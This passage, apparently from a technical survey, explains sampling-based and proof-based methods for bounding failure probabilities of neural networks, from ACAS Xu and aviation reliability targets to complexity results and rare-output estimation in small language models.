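The computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer because the copula must have a value for every combination of the neurons' intervals. ACAS Xu networks have 50 neurons per hidden layer, so ten intervals per neuron would mean 10⁵⁰ combinations per layer. The 2026 paper has no implementation, so it is not yet known how wide the bounds become in practice.

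The example network suggests that the method needs fairly informative copula bounds. If nothing is known about the dependence, each cell in a 100 by 100 grid has a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of at least 0.01. The upper limits of the 2,500 cells with a ≥ 1 then total at least 25, so the upper bound on the probability that y₂ reaches 2 is 1. The true probability is 0.25, because these cells fill 25 columns, each with a known probability of 0.01. The linear programme finds this value because it keeps the column totals as constraints, which are lost when each cell has only its own limits.

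## Bounds from samples

An engineer who can record both sensors at once can run the network on the recorded pairs and count how often the output crosses its limit. If the pairs are independent of one another, the count gives a confidence bound on the failure probability for any network weights and input distribution, so she does not need to know the sensors' copula.

### Counting failures

Let p be the unknown failure probability. On N independent inputs, each run fails with probability p, like the toss of a biased coin, so the number of failures k has a binomial distribution. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed share k/N is likely to be from p:

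P(|k/N − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²).

Setting the right side equal to δ gives the number of samples that guarantees an error below ε with confidence 1 − δ:

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

An error of 0.01 at 95% confidence requires N = 18,445 samples. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula, so a photograph classifier with 3,072 inputs needs as many samples as the example unit, although each run takes longer.

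The Clopper-Pearson interval is an exact method, computed directly from the binomial distribution. For 58 failures in 1,000 runs, it gives 0.044 to 0.074. The upper limit is the failure probability p at which 58 or fewer failures would have probability 2.5%, and the lower limit is the value at which 58 or more would. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.015 to 0.101 for the same data, nearly three times as wide, because it allows for p = 1/2, where the count varies most. When p is near 0.06, Clopper-Pearson needs roughly 2,500 samples to reach an error of 0.01.

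Unlike most proofs, sampling runs the deployed program, so the result includes the effects of rounding.

The confidence level holds only if the engineer fixes the network and N before she looks at the results. Suppose she tests 20 candidate networks that all narrowly miss the requirement, and each has a 5% chance of passing its test. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one network passes.

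### Rare failures

If p is the failure probability, N independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^N. Values of p for which this is below 5% are ruled out at 95% confidence, which leaves

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

If none of n independent runs fails, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n at 95% confidence. A thousand runs without failure therefore give a bound of 0.3%, and a bound of one in a billion takes about three billion. If one run fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. Hoeffding's inequality is impractical here because it would require 1.5 × 10¹⁸ runs for the one-in-a-billion bound.

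Three billion runs of a small network are feasible, because each run of an ACAS Xu network takes about 13,000 multiplications and one graphics card can do trillions per second. Tests of a whole system are much slower. In *SAVER*, Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024) ran a simulator of a taxiing aircraft 381 times in two hours. At that speed, three billion runs would take about 1,800 years.

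If the assumed input distribution differs from the true one by one in a million in total variation, the simulation cannot establish an upper bound below about one in a million on the true probability, however many samples it draws.

### Aviation targets

For life-critical systems such as flight control, the traditional target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of 1 to 10 hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to verify such a target. A system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ in ten hours runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Even 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

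The target is even stricter for a single run of the software. A controller that reads its inputs ten times a second runs 360,000 times in ten hours, so each run may fail with probability at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Three billion runs of a network without a failure would still be consistent with a failure on about one flight in 2,800.

Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the falling failure rate as programmers find and fix bugs. They fitted such a model to six programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

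The other shortcut is to let three separately written programs vote. If each fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. But the programs may share mistakes, and when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more coincident failures than independence predicts. Tests cannot establish independence at the level aviation needs, because if joint failures occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred years of testing will most likely show none. An engineer who combines several neural networks trained on the same data faces the same difficulty.

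Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 with a Bayesian argument. Suppose that a system has run for t hours without failure, and that all failure rates seemed equally plausible beforehand. Averaging over the rates that remain plausible, the probability that it survives another s hours is

t / (t + s).

The chance of surviving another t hours is therefore only 1/2. For the probability of failure in the next ten hours to be as low as 10⁻⁹, t must be about 10¹⁰ hours, the same figure as before. Someone who starts with strong evidence of reliability needs less testing, but that evidence has to come from a source other than the testing.

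Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that one can justify scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

These arguments apply to testing, not to proofs that cover a whole region of inputs. At moderate probabilities, though, sampling often gives far tighter bounds than the available proofs. For ACAS Xu network 1-6, a proof using zonotopes bounded the failure probability at 2%, but the estimate was 0.002%. If that estimate is right, a million runs would produce about 20 failures, and the Clopper-Pearson interval would run from 0.0012% to 0.0031%.

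### Sampling where the failures are

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution under which failures are common and then corrects for the change. If f is the real input density and q is the density used for sampling, a failure at input x counts as f(x)/q(x) failures. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs, N, estimates the failure probability. The estimate is right on average only if q is positive at every failing input that can occur under f.

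Suppose the limit for the example unit is 2.9. With independent uniform errors, z reaches 2.9 with probability 0.000625. This requires a to be at least 1.9 and b to be at least 0.9, because a never exceeds 2 and b never exceeds 1. Those pairs form a square with probability 0.00125, and z reaches the limit in half of it. The engineer draws all her samples from the square and multiplies the fraction that fail by 0.00125. If 500 of 1,000 samples fail, Clopper-Pearson gives an interval from 0.00059 to 0.00066 for the probability of failure. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.5 million runs for the same precision.

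This works because she has proved that no failures lie outside the square. Suppose that the network also fails in an equally large region near the opposite corner, so that the true probability is 0.00125. As a precaution, she draws 0.1% of her samples from the whole rectangle. The estimate is now correct on average, but 99.9% of experiments with 1,000 samples never hit the other region, and their estimates are about 0.000625, half the true value. The usual error estimate does not reveal the problem, because it is calculated from the spread of the observed weights. A valid confidence bound must allow for the largest weight that any failing input could have, which is 1,000 here. With that weight, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that contains all of [0, 1].

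A range verifier can supply the missing proof. Branch and bound leaves a list of undecided boxes, and the engineer can restrict sampling to those. In the grid of 256 cells, the satisfied cells had probability 0.047 and the undecided ones 0.031. If 500 of 1,000 samples from the undecided cells reach the limit of 2, the 95% confidence interval for the total probability runs from 0.0615 to 0.0635. With 1,000 samples from the whole input distribution, the interval was 15 times as wide.

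Multilevel splitting finds rare failures in stages, by splitting the event rather than the input space. The program draws random inputs, keeps those whose output exceeds a low threshold, and makes modified copies of them that stay above it. It repeats this with higher thresholds, then multiplies the shares that pass each one to estimate the probability of failure. In the example unit, thresholds of 1, 2, 2.5, 2.75 and so on each let through a quarter of the remaining probability. Fifteen such steps reach an event with a probability just below one in a billion, so a few thousand runs per step can replace billions.

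The product would be easy to bound if the samples at each threshold were independent draws from the right distribution, but they are modified copies of a few earlier samples, and the modifications may not spread them out enough. If a network's output rises gradually towards one failing corner and also has a narrow spike elsewhere, all the surviving samples can end up near the corner, and the estimate then omits the spike. Standard error formulas for splitting hold in the limit of many samples, so they do not guarantee the accuracy of a particular run.

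### What samples contain about dependence

Joint recordings include the dependence between the inputs. If the sensors drift together because they share a power supply, that shared drift appears in the recorded pairs and affects the failure count. The engineer does not have to describe the dependence or notice it.

A simulation includes only the dependence between inputs that its model specifies. If the engineer draws a and b independently, her estimate of the probability that z reaches 2 approaches 0.0625, and with a million samples the 95% interval is only 0.001 wide. But if she has tested the sensors only separately, the true probability can be anything up to 0.25. More simulated samples would narrow the interval around 0.0625 without showing whether the sensors are in fact independent.

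The same assumption can enter through real data. Suppose she has 1,000 readings of a from Monday and 1,000 of b from Tuesday, and pairs them at random. The random pairing makes the two errors independent in her sample.

### Tolerance limits

Instead of counting failures, one can record the largest output in a sample and ask how much of the distribution lies above it. Samuel Wilks answered this in 1942. If the outputs have a continuous distribution, the largest of n samples has at least a share R of the distribution below it with probability

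1 − Rⁿ.

The largest of n independent sampled outputs can serve as an upper limit on the output. Let t be the level that a single output stays below with probability R. The limit is too low only if all n samples fall below t, which has probability Rⁿ. For R = 0.95, it takes 59 samples to bring this probability below 5% and so give 95% confidence in the limit. The calculation is the same as for runs without failure.

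With 59 samples, Wilks's formula guarantees only that, in 95% of such experiments, at most 5% of future outputs exceed the largest sample. It does not bound the output's range. In the example unit with independent uniform errors, the largest of 59 samples is typically about 2.6, while the true maximum is 3. For 95% confidence that at least 95% of outputs lie between the smallest and largest samples, n must be at least 93. With 59 samples, that confidence is only 80%.

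In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) use tolerance limits to map where a network is safe. Their algorithm, ε-ProVe, works like branch and bound but tests each box with 3,500 random points instead of a range verifier. A box counts as safe if all its points are safe, and as unsafe if all are unsafe. The algorithm splits mixed boxes until they reach a minimum size. With 99.9% confidence, at most 0.5% of the volume of each "safe" box is unsafe.

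That confidence must hold for many boxes at once. The proof accounts only for the boxes the algorithm returns, but every box it tests is another chance to accept a bad one by luck. With 3,500 sample points, the 99.9% confidence still holds for up to about 40,000 tests. The guarantee also limits the unsafe share of a box's volume, which equals the probability of an unsafe input only if inputs are uniformly distributed. If the real inputs cluster in the unsafe 0.5% of a box, most of them may fail.

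On a network with two inputs, ε-ProVe found in 0.4 seconds that at least 78.5% of the input space was safe. An exact method gave 79.1% after almost four hours. On a robot navigation network with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe gave 64.7% after 61 seconds, while a million ordinary samples gave 67.6% in 0.6 seconds. Ordinary sampling is better for someone who wants only the percentage, but ε-ProVe also shows where the safe regions are, which helps with retraining. Its speed alone is not a reason to choose it over a method that gives proofs, since Boetius and colleagues report that their sound tool PV compares favourably even with ε-ProVe.

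### Scenario optimisation and SAVER

Scenario optimisation chooses the best design that works on every one of N random samples. It guarantees with confidence 1 − β that the chosen design also works with probability at least 1 − Δ on new inputs, if

N ≥ (1/Δ) · (e/(e − 1)) · (ln(1/β) + n),

where n is the number of adjustable quantities. The constraints must be convex in those quantities, but the network itself can be any function.

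SAVER is a Python toolbox that applies this idea to a safe set of outputs. For each sample, it computes the signed distance from the output to the edge of the set, negative inside and positive outside. The only adjustable quantity is θ, the distance by which to enlarge the set, and SAVER sets θ to the largest signed distance observed. If θ is negative, the set could shrink and still contain every sampled output.

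The toolbox also offers a method based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which estimates the whole distribution of the signed distance to within a chosen error. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues tried both methods on three problems, at 99.9% confidence:

| Requirement | Probability required | Samples, DKW | Samples, scenario | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU network: output within 20,000 of the origin | 0.999 | 3,800,452 | 12,510 | yes |
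| Digit classifier: recognises a noisy 7 | 0.99 | 38,005 | 1,251 | no |
| Taxiing aircraft: within 1 metre of the centreline | 0.9 | 381 | 126 | no |

The small network receives inputs from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance. Cantelli's inequality requires both, so it does not apply here, but the sampling bounds need no moments. In the aircraft test, a network processes a noisy camera image, and a simple controller uses the network's output to steer.

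A negative result from the scenario method is weaker evidence than a positive one, because a single unsafe sample is enough to produce it, and one failure in 1,251 runs is compatible with a failure probability far below 1%. The method also uses more samples than necessary. With one adjustable quantity, the solution is the largest sample, so Wilks's formula applies and 6,905 samples would be enough instead of the 12,510.

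The DKW results need a correction. When SAVER computes θ by this method, it picks the value that contains a share 1 − Δ of the samples. The true share may be lower by the allowed error ε, so the guaranteed share is only 1 − Δ − ε. For the aircraft, Δ and ε are both 0.1, so the enlarged limit of 1.9 metres from the centreline has a guaranteed probability of 0.8, not the required 0.9. The scenario method gives a limit of 2.25 metres, which has the full 0.9 guarantee.

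For the Cauchy inputs, the DKW method shrinks the radius from 20,000 to about 770, and the scenario method shrinks it to about 16,200. The scenario radius is so large because it must contain the most extreme of 12,510 heavy-tailed samples. The DKW radius has a proven probability of 0.998 instead of 0.999. An exact binomial calculation on the same samples would raise the proven probability to 0.999 with a radius about 5% larger.

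### Sampled ranges inside a verifier

Loose limits on the numbers entering the ReLUs make CROWN's output bounds loose. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, replace the proved limits with sampled ones. Their method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on random inputs from the region, records the smallest and largest value at each neuron, and uses these values to draw CROWN's straight lines. The sampled ranges can be narrower than the true ranges but never wider, so the lines may fail to enclose the ReLU for some inputs.

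The simpler version of PT-LiRPA gives a Wilks-type guarantee that, with a chosen confidence, CROWN's linear bound holds on at least a share R of the input region. The proof applies the one-sided formula to a two-sided range, so the guarantee needs somewhat more samples than stated. A more basic objection is that such a guarantee doesn't require a verifier. If 4,603 uniform samples from the region all satisfy the property, then with 99% confidence at least 99.9% of the region does.

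PT-LiRPA widens each sampled range to cover every input, using a correction that depends on the gaps between the most extreme samples. If the smallest values lie close together, the true minimum is probably not much lower. The correction comes from a theorem in extreme value theory that describes the limit of infinitely many samples and assumes that the values near the minimum follow a particular type of distribution. A narrow spike that no sample hits does not affect the gaps, so the widened range is not a confidence bound in the sense of Hoeffding or Clopper-Pearson.

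A corrected sampled range can miss part of the exact output range even for a small network. In one example with two inputs, the exact range is [−33.0, 18.89] and the corrected sampled range is [−34.02, 18.83], which misses the maximum. Marzari and colleagues use this example to explain why PT-LiRPA passes its sampled ranges to CROWN instead of reporting them directly. CROWN alone gives [−42, 24.3], and with the corrected ranges it gives [−34.9, 24.3], which contains the exact range. The slack in CROWN's linear bounds makes up for the sampling error here, but it is not guaranteed to do so in general.

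A finite number of samples can give a guarantee if one knows how fast the neuron's value can change, because a sample then only has to fall close enough to the true minimum. In a unit cube, placing a sample within 0.1 of a given interior point with 95% confidence takes about 57,000 samples for five inputs and about 10¹⁷ for 16.

Marzari and colleagues added PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN and ran both versions on tasks from the 2022 and 2023 verification competitions:

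| Benchmark | Properties | Undecided, original | Undecided, with PT-LiRPA | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 3 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 26 s, then 16 s |
| Two-level lattice networks | 32 | 0 | 0 | 90 s, then 92 s |
| Photographs with uneven lighting | 72 | 2 | 0 | 1,554 s, then 409 s |
| TinyImageNet | 24 | 6 | 0 | 1,430 s, then 426 s |

All eight newly decided properties were reported safe. The original verifier could not decide them, so the experiment does not show whether these answers are correct. The two versions reported the same totals on ACAS Xu and the lattice networks, which is some evidence that the sampled ranges rarely cause errors. In a separate test on image classifiers, PT-LiRPA certified noise levels 1.6 to 3.6 times as high as CROWN's.

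The stated confidence of at least 99% is probably too high for the competition tasks. It accounts for possible errors at every neuron in only one round of sampling, but branch and bound draws new samples for every subproblem. A run with 100 subproblems has 100 rounds in which some range may be too narrow.

### Randomized smoothing

A probability estimated from samples normally describes random inputs and guarantees nothing about inputs chosen by an adversary. Randomized smoothing overcomes this limitation by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier runs the original network on many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added, and returns the most frequent class.

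In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how far an adversary must move the input to change the answer. Let p be the probability that the original network returns class A on a noisy copy of x, with p above 1/2. Then the smoothed classifier returns A for every input closer to x than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is again the standard Gaussian distribution function and distance is Euclidean. Moving the input by r shifts the centre of the noise by r. The network that loses the most probability for a given shift is one that returns A exactly on one side of a flat boundary, perpendicular to the shift. For that network, the probability of A drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above 1/2 until r reaches the stated radius.

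Sampling gives a lower limit on p, the probability that a noisy copy of the input receives class A. If 990 of 1,000 noisy copies receive class A, then p is at least 0.983 with 95% confidence. For σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.53. The guarantee covers every input within that distance, including those an adversary would choose, and it can be wrong only if the sampled limit on p is wrong.

The designer generates the noise, so its distribution is known exactly. But the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the original network may still misclassify inputs right next to x. In deployment, the smoothed classifier also has to estimate the most frequent class from a finite number of noisy copies, which adds a small chance of error to each prediction.

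Rare failures are hard to rule out by sampling, and this also limits the certified radius. If all N copies receive class A, p is at least about 1 − 3/N. A thousand copies can therefore certify a radius of at most 2.7σ, and a million at most 4.5σ. A larger σ increases the radius, but the original network must then correctly classify much noisier inputs.

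## How difficulty grows with the inputs and the network

Sampling takes as many runs for a photograph classifier as for the example unit, but proofs tend to get harder as problems grow. Within two minutes, the box-splitting tool PV settled most of the ACAS Xu problems, which have five inputs, but few of the photograph problems, which have 3,072. Better algorithms can close part of that gap, but complexity theory makes it unlikely that any algorithm will close it for every network.

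### From a Boolean formula to a network

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has any input that violates a given property is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if one can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This problem is in NP because one can check a candidate input by running the network. A problem in NP is NP-complete if it is also NP-hard, as is finding the best possible bounds for a sum of several variables. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for NP-complete problems.

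The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, where the task is to find how many solutions exist. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved that counting the inputs for which a network violates a given property is #P-complete. Dividing this count by the number of possible inputs gives the probability of a violation under a uniform distribution.

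The proof turns a Boolean formula into a network. Take three variables, each true or false, and the formula

(x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₃).

Write 1 for true and 0 for false.

1. Replace "not x" with 1 − x.
2. For each bracket, add up its three terms to get q, and compute y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q). This is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is.
3. Add up the values of y. The total equals the number of brackets exactly when the whole formula is true.

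The resulting network has two hidden neurons and the output

2 − max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂ − x₃).

The network outputs 1 for (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), and 2 for the other six assignments. If three fair coins set the inputs, the output is 2 with probability 6/8. With n variables, multiplying this probability by 2ⁿ gives the number of assignments that make the formula true, so anyone who can compute the probability exactly can count those assignments.

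Marzari and colleagues take the inputs to be 0 or 1. With fractional inputs, the construction breaks down, because setting every input to 0.5 gives each bracket a total of 1.5, and the network then reports "true" even for a formula that no assignment satisfies. A steep ramp in front of each input repairs this. Let u be uniform on [0, 1], and let

x = max(0, K(u − ½) + ½) − max(0, K(u − ½) − ½).

Then x is exactly 0 or 1 unless u falls on the ramp, which has width 1/K. For three inputs and K = 50, the probability that at least one u falls on the ramp is at most 0.06. The probability of output 2 is therefore within 0.06 of 6/8, and rounding it to the nearest eighth recovers the count. For n inputs, K must exceed n · 2ⁿ⁺¹, a number with slightly more than n binary digits. Exact probabilities are therefore as hard to compute for continuous inputs as for binary ones.

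Probabilities can be hard to compute even when finding a failure is trivial. If a formula contains no "not", setting every variable to 1 makes it true, but Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that counting the satisfying assignments of such formulas is #P-complete, even when each clause has only two variables.

Boetius and colleagues conclude that probabilistic verification is #P-hard, but add that this does not determine which problems one can solve in practice. The theorems concern the hardest networks of each size, which training does not aim to produce.

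### Additive and relative accuracy

An engineer rarely needs the exact probability p. An estimate has additive error ε if it lies between p − ε and p + ε. It has relative accuracy c if it lies between p/c and cp.

Sampling achieves a fixed additive error with little computation. But suppose a formula with 100 variables has either one satisfying assignment or none. The corresponding network then outputs "true" with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 8 × 10⁻³¹, or zero. The estimate "0, give or take 0.01" is correct in both cases. A method with guaranteed relative accuracy must return a positive number in the first case and 0 in the second, so it would decide whether the formula has a satisfying assignment. This is the NP-complete problem again, whether c is 2 or a million. Allowing a small chance of error hardly helps, since most computer scientists also doubt that fast randomised algorithms for NP-complete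 problems exist.

The argument holds only if the probabilities can be extremely small. If the engineer knows that p is at least 10⁻⁹, sampling can estimate it to within a given relative error, but a relative error of 10% takes about 400 billion runs.

Sampling gives only additive accuracy, and only with some confidence rather than certainty. It is an open question whether a fast algorithm could prove an additive error of at most 0.01 for every network. Neither hardness theorem rules this out. Such an algorithm must exist if fast randomised algorithms can always be replaced by fast deterministic ones, as is widely conjectured, but nobody has found one.

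Marzari and colleagues follow their hardness proof with a randomised algorithm, CountingProVe. It cuts the input box into two parts, each containing about half of the violations found by sampling, and keeps one part at random. After s cuts, it counts the violations in the remaining part exactly and multiplies by 2ˢ. Each violating input survives with probability 2⁻ˢ, so the result is correct on average. By Markov's inequality, the result exceeds 2^β times the true count with probability at most 2^(−β). The algorithm divides by 2^β, repeats the procedure t times, and keeps the smallest result as a lower confidence bound. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this bound is too high with probability below 1%. Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound on the violations.

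On a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, an exact counter took 234 minutes to find a violation rate of 20.78%. CountingProVe took 42 minutes to return an interval from 19.7% to 22.6%. With five or ten inputs, the exact counter did not finish in 24 hours. These comparisons leave out ordinary sampling, which does much better. CountingProVe uses 1.5 million sample points to place a single cut, and ordinary sampling with that many points would estimate the rate to within 0.13 percentage points at 99% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality.

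A range verifier is better at showing that a probability is exactly zero. For property 2 on ACAS Xu network 3-3, CountingProVe took about four hours to give an interval of 0 to 2.54% for the probability of a violation, while α,β-CROWN proved in 74 seconds that no input violates the property.

### Counting boxes

Branch and bound proves additive bounds, and the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs determines its cost. Suppose that n inputs are independent and uniform, and halve every side of the input box k times. This produces 2^(kn) equal boxes. The boundary has n − 1 dimensions, so it crosses about C · 2^(k(n−1)) of them, where C depends on its area and angle. Each box has probability 2^(−kn), which leaves

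C · 2^(−k)

of the probability undecided. Another round of halving cuts this gap in half but multiplies the number of undecided boxes by 2ⁿ⁻¹. For the example unit, n is 2, which is why the undecided cells in its table went from 2 to 4 to 8. The factor is 16 for five inputs and 256 for nine.

Reaching a gap of ε takes about Cⁿ/εⁿ⁻¹ undecided boxes. With C = 1, as for a flat boundary at right angles to one input, the numbers for a gap of 0.01 are:

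| Inputs | Undecided boxes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 10⁸ |
| 9 | 10¹⁶ |
| 30 | 10⁵⁸ |
| 784 | 10¹⁵⁶⁶ |

A well-placed cut would settle that particular boundary at once, but the table shows how the count grows when no cut fits the boundary exactly. Slanted boundaries raise the count further. If a network fails when five inputs between 0 and 1 add up to more than 2.5, C is about 3, and the count rises from 10⁸ to about 2.4 × 10¹⁰. Cutting only the undecided boxes, as branch and bound does, does not change the exponent.

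The ACAS Xu results of Boetius and colleagues allow a rough check. With five inputs, 60 times as much computation should make the interval 60^(1/4), or about 2.8, times narrower. Between one minute and one hour, the intervals for the three networks became 2.6, 2.6 and 7.4 times narrower.

Halving the error of a sampling estimate takes four times as many runs, regardless of the number of inputs. For a proof by boxes with n inputs, the factor is 2ⁿ⁻¹, which equals 4 when n = 3. With more than three inputs, a confidence bound therefore tightens faster than a proof by boxes.

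The constant C can matter as much as the exponent. C is small when little probability lies near the boundary. If C is 0.1, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes only about 1,000 undecided boxes with five inputs, but 10 million with nine. Rare failures often mean a small C, which may be why useful proofs exist for ACAS Xu.

A network can also be hard with a single input. The tent function

t(x) = 2max(0, x) − 4max(0, x − ½)

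rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output back into it 20 times gives a network with 20 layers of two neurons, and its output crosses the level ½ at 2²⁰ points, about a million. Every box produced by the first 20 rounds of halving contains outputs on both sides of ½. The proved interval for the probability of exceeding ½ stays at [0, 1] until branch and bound has cut about a million boxes, even with perfect range bounds. A few thousand samples would show that the probability is close to ½.

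### When structure reduces the cost

The exponent depends on the total number of inputs, including those that hardly affect the output. If the output depends on only m of the inputs, splitting only those is enough, and the exponent falls to m − 1. In the example network, whether y₂ reaches 2 depends only on a, so with exact range bounds, a single cut at a = 1 is enough to decide both pieces.

A margin can account for inputs that have a small effect. Suppose hundreds of extra inputs feed into the example unit, so that z = max(0, a + b + c), and a range verifier proves that their combined effect c lies between −0.05 and 0.05. Then z reaches 2 whenever a + b is at least 2.05, and only if a + b is at least 1.95. With a and b independent and uniform, the probability that z reaches 2 is therefore between 0.056 and 0.069. These bounds hold for any number of extra inputs with this combined range,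 however c depends on a and b.

The uncertainty may also have fewer dimensions than the input. A small colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, but if only the brightness and contrast of the scene are uncertain, each number is a linear function of two unknowns. The engineer can put that linear function in front of the network as an extra layer and split two inputs instead of 3,072. The guarantee then covers changes in lighting but not separate noise in each pixel. If pixel noise shifts the output by more than τ with probability at most δ, she can account for the noise afterwards by moving the limit by τ and widening the probability bound by δ.

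BaB-prob, the method of Wang and Tsiotras, splits on neurons. A branch with m sign conditions involves m + 1 linear functions, one for each condition and one for the property. If the input is Gaussian, these functions are jointly Gaussian, so the branch's probability is an integral over at most m + 1 dimensions, even if the network has thousands of inputs. The amount of computation then depends mainly on how many neurons the noise can switch on or off. That number is small when the noise is small, and it usually grows with the noise and the size of the network.

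### The largest proved cases

These are the largest experiments described so far in which the method proves its probability bounds instead of estimating them. In the last three rows, the question is whether the property holds with probability at least 0.95 under Gaussian noise around a fixed input.

| Inputs | Network | Method | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ACAS Xu, 300 neurons | Probabilistic hulls | intervals 0.015 to 0.076 wide | 47 to 386 s |
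| 7 | Income prediction, 10 neurons | PV | fairness question settled | under 30 min |
| 9 | Rocket lander, 100 neurons | Probabilistic hulls | intervals 0.08 to 0.65 wide | 13 to 34 s |
| 9 | Rocket lander | Zonotopic structures | upper limits of 0.06% to 3.4% | under 90 s |
| 30 | safeNLP text classifiers | PV | 41.5% of problems settled | about 9 s if settled |
| 400 to 800 | Convolutional networks (collins_rul_cnn) | PV | 93.5% settled | about 2 s if settled |
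| 3,072 | CIFAR-100 photograph classifiers | PROVEN | 49% settled | 0.17 s |

Methods that start with a wide interval and tighten it with more computation can handle about nine inputs at most. Li and colleagues already call the rocket lander high-dimensional, and they did not run plain branch and bound on it because they expected a combinatorial explosion. However, in a test without a time limit, PV gave the right answer for 30 tiny convolutional networks with 16 inputs.

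The successes with hundreds or thousands of inputs are consistent with the box counts because they involve almost no splitting. On the 22 digit and photograph classifiers that Wang and Tsiotras trained, counting 120 seconds for each unsolved problem accounts for nearly all of PV's average time, which leaves less than a second for each solved one. PV therefore either succeeded almost immediately or not at all, and PROVEN never splits. These results show that linear bounds over a small noise region are often tight enough to prove a probability of 0.95, but not that anyone can compute a narrow interval when the probability is, say, 0.6.

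### Rare outputs of language models

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Tokens have no natural order, so splitting the inputs into boxes makes little sense. There are also too many sequences to check one by one, since ten tokens from a vocabulary of 48,262 can form about 7 × 10⁴⁶ sequences. The work described below estimates probabilities without proving bounds on them.

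In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for this task, which they call low probability estimation, on small transformer language models with one, two or four layers. Each method estimated the probability that a particular token would receive the highest score when the input tokens were drawn independently from a stated distribution. These probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each method could run the model 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once.

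The reference values came from 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ would occur only about four times in that many inputs, and four occurrences give a 95% interval from 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁹. The reference values for the rarest tokens may therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. One samples tokens more often if they tend to raise the target's score, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole sequences, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

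Another approach, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, estimates the probability of the rare output without searching for inputs that trigger it. It records the model's internal activations just before the output layer and splits each recorded vector into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so n runs yield n² synthetic activations, and counts how many would produce the target token. This is valid if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent, like the errors a and b = |a| − 1 in the example unit. The dependence may be strongest in the tails, where the rare output occurs.

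Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolating from activations, and both did better than a baseline that represents ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find a triggering input, which can be as hard as the NP-complete search problem. Extrapolation avoids the search by assuming something about the activations. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate can be far off with no sign of it in the samples.

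Importance sampling can guarantee a lower bound on the true probability. By Markov's inequality, an estimate that is never negative and is correct on average exceeds 20 times the true probability at most 5% of the time. An estimate of 10⁻⁷ therefore gives a lower bound of 5 × 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence. But a safety case needs an upper bound, and an estimate of zero may only mean that the search failed.

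Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply multilevel splitting to the activations. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to recorded activations, then move a population of simulated activations step by step towards the region where the target token scores highest. In its ideal form, splitting gives the correct probability on average, but here that is the probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the real one.

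Which method looks best depends on how one scores the errors. Wu and Hilton use the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

for an estimate q of a true probability p. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, one ten times too low costs 6.7, and an estimate of zero costs infinitely much. Wu and Hilton avoid the infinity by adjusting each method's estimates with a fitted formula. Parulekar and Liu object that the fit requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in deployment, and propose a loss that stays finite at zero. When they penalised both directions about equally, splitting beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could come out ahead because it tends to overestimate. That tendency is useful for a cautious audit, but it does not turn the estimate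 into an upper bound.

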